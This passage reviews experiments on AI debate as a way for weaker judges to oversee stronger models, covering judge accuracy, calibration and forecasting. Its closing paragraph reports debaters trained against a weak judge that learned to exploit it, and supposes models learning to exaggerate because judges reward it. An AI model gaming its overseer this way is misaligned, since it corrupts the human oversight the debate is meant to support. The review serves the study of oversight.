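Medical claims are closer to the question about Alice and Bob's drug. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against journal articles and labelled true or false. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less effectively than surgical masks.

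The judges were 68 people in the United States, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half sceptical of those views. At the start of each session, the judge decided whether a claim was true and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. After three rounds of debate or consultancy with GPT-4o, which had relevant sources to cite, the judge answered again. Rahman and colleagues assigned the sides, and each consultant had a 50% chance of arguing for the right answer. There were 448 sessions of each kind.

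| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate raised accuracy by about seven points for both mainstream and sceptical judges. The paper's headline improvement for mainstream judges, 15.2 points, is larger because it compares debate with consultancy, which lowered their accuracy. The same comparison for sceptical judges gave a difference of 4.7 points, which could be due to chance.

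Much of debate's advantage over consultancy was that judges abandoned right answers less often. Mainstream judges switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of consultancies. When a consultant argued against a judge's correct answer, only 49% of judges kept it. Debate wasn't clearly better at correcting mistakes. Among judges who started out wrong and highly confident, 33% changed to the right answer after a debate and 42% after a consultancy, but that difference could be due to chance.

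#### Confidence after the debate

The judges' final confidence had a Brier score of 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies. Always saying 50% would have scored 0.25, which is better than the judges did after consultancies. After debates, they were right about 70% of the time, so they would have scored better, at 0.21, by always reporting 70% confidence. Their ratings were too high, especially above 80%, and this worsened their score more than being surer of some answers than others improved it.

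The rating scale may explain some of the problem. Someone choosing between true and false should be at least 50% confident in the answer they pick, but some judges gave first ratings of 40 or less. They may have been reporting how sure they felt rather than a probability.

Rahman and colleagues also compared judges' confidence before and after each session. Debate moved both sceptical and mainstream judges about 15 points towards the truth. Consultancy moved sceptical judges 7 points towards the truth and mainstream judges 13 points away from it.

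#### Judges with a persona

When GPT-4o judged the debates, it was as accurate as the human judges (69.8%). Its accuracy rose to 77.3% when Rahman and colleagues told it to take on the background and beliefs of one of the participants, and to 78.5% when they also told the debaters about this persona. GPT-4o was also the debater, so the judge may already have had much of the information the debaters gave it.

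Although the evidence on the topic was uncertain, every claim was scored as either true or false, and each debater had to defend one of those labels. A debater who thought the studies supported a probability of 70% could not win by saying so.

### A critic who is free to agree

A debater assigned a side may have to argue for something it doesn't believe. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, from May 2026, avoided this by not assigning sides. One model, the proposer, solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and argued for its own solution. The same model, acting as critic, chose whether to agree. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct, and the researchers checked its verdict against software tests or the puzzle's hidden solution. In the consultancy baseline, the proposer defended its solution without a critic.

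The gains in the next table are in macro-F1, a measure that gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. The last two columns show how often the judge checked the reasoning for itself when its verdict was right.

| Debater and judge | Gain from debate | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | 15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
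| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | 14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | 14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | 1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

The last two results could be due to chance. With a simpler prompt, the gain for the larger Qwen pair was 7.3 points.

Debate helped in the three pairings where the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often just summarised the critic's objections. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and the three that benefited were also the most capable, so general ability may explain part of the difference.

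Most of the gain came from judges rejecting wrong solutions. In the three successful pairings, they accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong solutions after debate than after consultancy. Leaving out the rebuttals made no measurable difference, so a single objection from the critic was enough.

A critic can easily demonstrate a programming error by naming an input that makes the program fail. If Alice objects that Bob's 95% estimate is too high, the judge has no such test. The researchers hope that their results will carry over to subjects where answers are harder to verify, but they haven't tested this.

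### Experts who may change their minds

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (July 2026) compared debate with cooperative discussion in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*. They gave difficult multiple-choice questions to pairs of strong models and kept 620 cases in which the two disagreed and one of them was right. In the debates, each model defended its original answer for five turns. In the cooperative version, the models looked for the crux, the specific point on which their disagreement depended, and after each turn they could keep their own answer or adopt the other's.

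| What the judge saw | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Two independent sets of arguments | 57.0% |
| Cooperative discussion | 62.1% |

Choosing at random between the two models' answers would have given 50% accuracy, so the debates didn't help these weak judges decide which model to believe. Always following the more accurate model in each pair would have given 64.6%, slightly more than the cooperative discussion, but the organisers would have needed to know in advance which model was better on questions where the two disagreed.

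In the cooperative version, the models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and the judge almost always accepted their answer. This works badly when that answer is wrong. On the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test, judges were right about 38% of the time after GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 had talked to each other, compared with about 57% after reading their separate arguments. Jiang and colleagues also assume that the models are trying to find the truth. For a stronger judge, debate worked slightly better than cooperation.

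The models rated their confidence as high, medium or low, which Jiang and colleagues counted as 75%, 50% and 25% to calculate Brier scores. The scores averaged between 0.07 and 0.14 when a model held or moved to the right answer, and between 0.41 and 0.55 when it held or moved to the wrong one. Always reporting high confidence would produce roughly the same scores, 0.06 when right and 0.56 when wrong, although Jiang and colleagues conclude that the models were better calibrated when moving towards the truth. Only Claude Sonnet 4 was noticeably less confident when it was wrong.

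This matters for Alice and Bob because a cooperative discussion depends on the better-informed side being able to show how sure it is. The rules would also have to let them settle on a probability between their two estimates. In this experiment, Bob could have kept his 95% or adopted Alice's 70%, but he couldn't have moved to 80%.

### People and models judging the same debates

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026) covers 507 human judgements and more than 75,000 by language models. Claude Opus 4.5 argued assigned sides on 100 pairs of statements about little-known technologies. One debate was about whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only supported exploratory research. The researchers wrote the statements themselves and didn't have specialists check them. About half of the participants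 began with a mistaken general belief about the topic.

After reading or taking part in a single session, people's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate and went from 51.3% to 48.8% with consultancy. The debate group started about ten points lower, so it had more room to improve. Based on its percentages, that group appears to have had about 92 people, and a group of that size could easily reach 57.6% by guessing. The evidence that accuracy improved is therefore stronger than the evidence that judges ended up reliable.

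Judges were right more often when they were highly confident, but not as often as their confidence implied. Across the single-judge and group debates, 61.3% of all judgements were right, compared with 75% of those made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, so these highly confident judges were overconfident by at least ten points. Combining several people's votes and giving more weight to confident ones raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

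Language models mostly started out knowing the answers.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss were statistically significant. Some of the human judges held false general beliefs, and the researchers also instructed models to hold such beliefs. Debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy in that condition from 3.5% to 20.2%, but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 13.1% to 8.1%.

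Letting AI judges discuss a debate with one another could spread mistakes. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a judge who alone held the correct answer abandoned it 25.8% of the time, while a judge who alone held a wrong answer switched to the correct one 17.7% of the time. Panels that mixed different models showed the opposite pattern. Consensus among copies of one model is therefore a poor standard for scoring claims, even after the copies have discussed them.

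### Why the results differ

How much debate helps seems to depend mostly on whether the judge lacks information. In the experiments with stories, the debaters could quote a text that the judge had never seen. Khan and colleagues' AI judges started near 50% and gained a lot, whereas most of the AI judges in the October study started above 80% and could learn little from the debaters. The judge of Alice and Bob's debate hasn't read the trials, so debate could help by revealing their results. But even after both sides have reported the trials accurately, the judge has to decide what probability they support.

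Debate can also persuade a judge to abandon a correct answer. *From Argument Components to Graphs* (2026) had models debate how to classify the relations between parts of an argument. Debating every case improved 249 predictions and made 236 worse. Debate helped when the first model had low confidence, but when its confidence was high, 62% of the changes made the prediction worse. The researchers therefore used debate only for the least certain 14% of cases. That rule would be risky with a debater like Bob, because a confidently wrong answer would never be debated.

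The choice of baseline explains another part of the disagreement. In ordinary consultancy, half the time the judge hears only the wrong side, while every debate includes the right side. In Jiang and colleagues' baseline, judges read arguments for both answers without a debate, and they did better that way than with a debate. A weak baseline can't be the whole explanation, though, because adding a critic still helped in three of five pairings in the May study, where proposers could defend the answer they believed.

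The studies' results also differ on whether giving AI judges human beliefs makes them more accurate. Rahman and colleagues' personas made GPT-4o more accurate, but the October study's instructions to hold a belief left models close to human accuracy. The October paper suggests that its instructions overrode more of what the models already knew. If so, the judges may have been torn between playing their part and following the evidence, and we can learn little from that about how a person with a sincere belief would respond.

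### Discussing forecasts

Forecasting would be a better test of calibration, because debaters can state probabilities and researchers can later score them against the outcomes. If the debate takes place before the event, neither the debaters nor the judge can know the answer.

*The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025) had language models review one another's forecasts. Accuracy improved significantly in groups of three different models, but not in groups of copies of the same model. Giving the models extra information didn't help. The forecasters had no judge to persuade, so the experiment doesn't show whether an honest forecaster would win a debate.

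To show that the arguments themselves help, researchers need to compare the forecasts after a debate with a simple average of the forecasts before it. For the drug, Alice's and Bob's expected Brier scores are 0.210 and 0.2725, which average 0.241. The average of their forecasts, 82.5%, has a better expected score of 0.226 without any discussion.

| Forecast after the debate | Expected Brier score | Compared with simple averaging |
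|---|---|---|
| Both say 70% | 0.210 | 0.016 better |
| Both say 80% | 0.220 | 0.006 better |
| Both say 90% | 0.250 | 0.024 worse |

If a debate moved both forecasters to 80%, a before-and-after comparison would show an improvement of 0.021, but averaging their original forecasts would achieve nearly three quarters of that. Detecting the remaining 0.006 at two standard errors would take about 66 independent questions like this one. Averaging tends to help more when forecasters make different mistakes, so it is especially important to compare the gain from using three different models with the gain from averaging. The same problem arises with Irwin and colleagues' forecasting system, which tied each forecast to a graph of arguments.

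### Alice and Bob are still missing

The next table shows how each study set up its questions and positions.

| Study | What settled the answer | Who chose the positions | Probabilities from the debaters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | Answer key for a story | Researchers | Not collected |
| Khan and colleagues | Answer key for a story | Researchers | Not collected |
| Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues | Known mathematical answer | Researchers | Not collected |
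| Rahman and colleagues | Experts' true or false label | Researchers | Not collected |
| *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* | Software tests or a hidden solution | Debaters | Not collected |
| Jiang and colleagues | Answer key for an exam | Debaters | High, medium or low confidence |
| *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* | Researchers' own key | Researchers | Not collected |
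| *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* | Events | Forecasters | Forecasts, but no judge |

None of these experiments had one debater argue for a probability of 70% and another for 95%, so they can't show whether judges recognise when a debater has the right answer but is too confident in it. A judge who ended every debate 95% confident in the correct answer would have perfect accuracy, even if the debaters' evidence only supported 70% confidence.

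*What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) studies models debating matters of opinion, which have no answer key. It measures how much the models disagree and how their positions shift. These measures can show that a debate moved a probability from 70% to 85%, but not whether that change was justified.

The experiments also provide little evidence about debaters who choose to mislead. When researchers assigned the sides, the "dishonest" debater was following an instruction, and when the models chose their own answers, most of the wrong ones were probably sincere mistakes. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on today's models imitating dishonesty reasonably well when prompted. A model that had learned to exaggerate because judges rewarded exaggeration might do so more skilfully. The October study cites work by Wells and colleagues in which training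 with a weaker judge improved mathematical accuracy, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.
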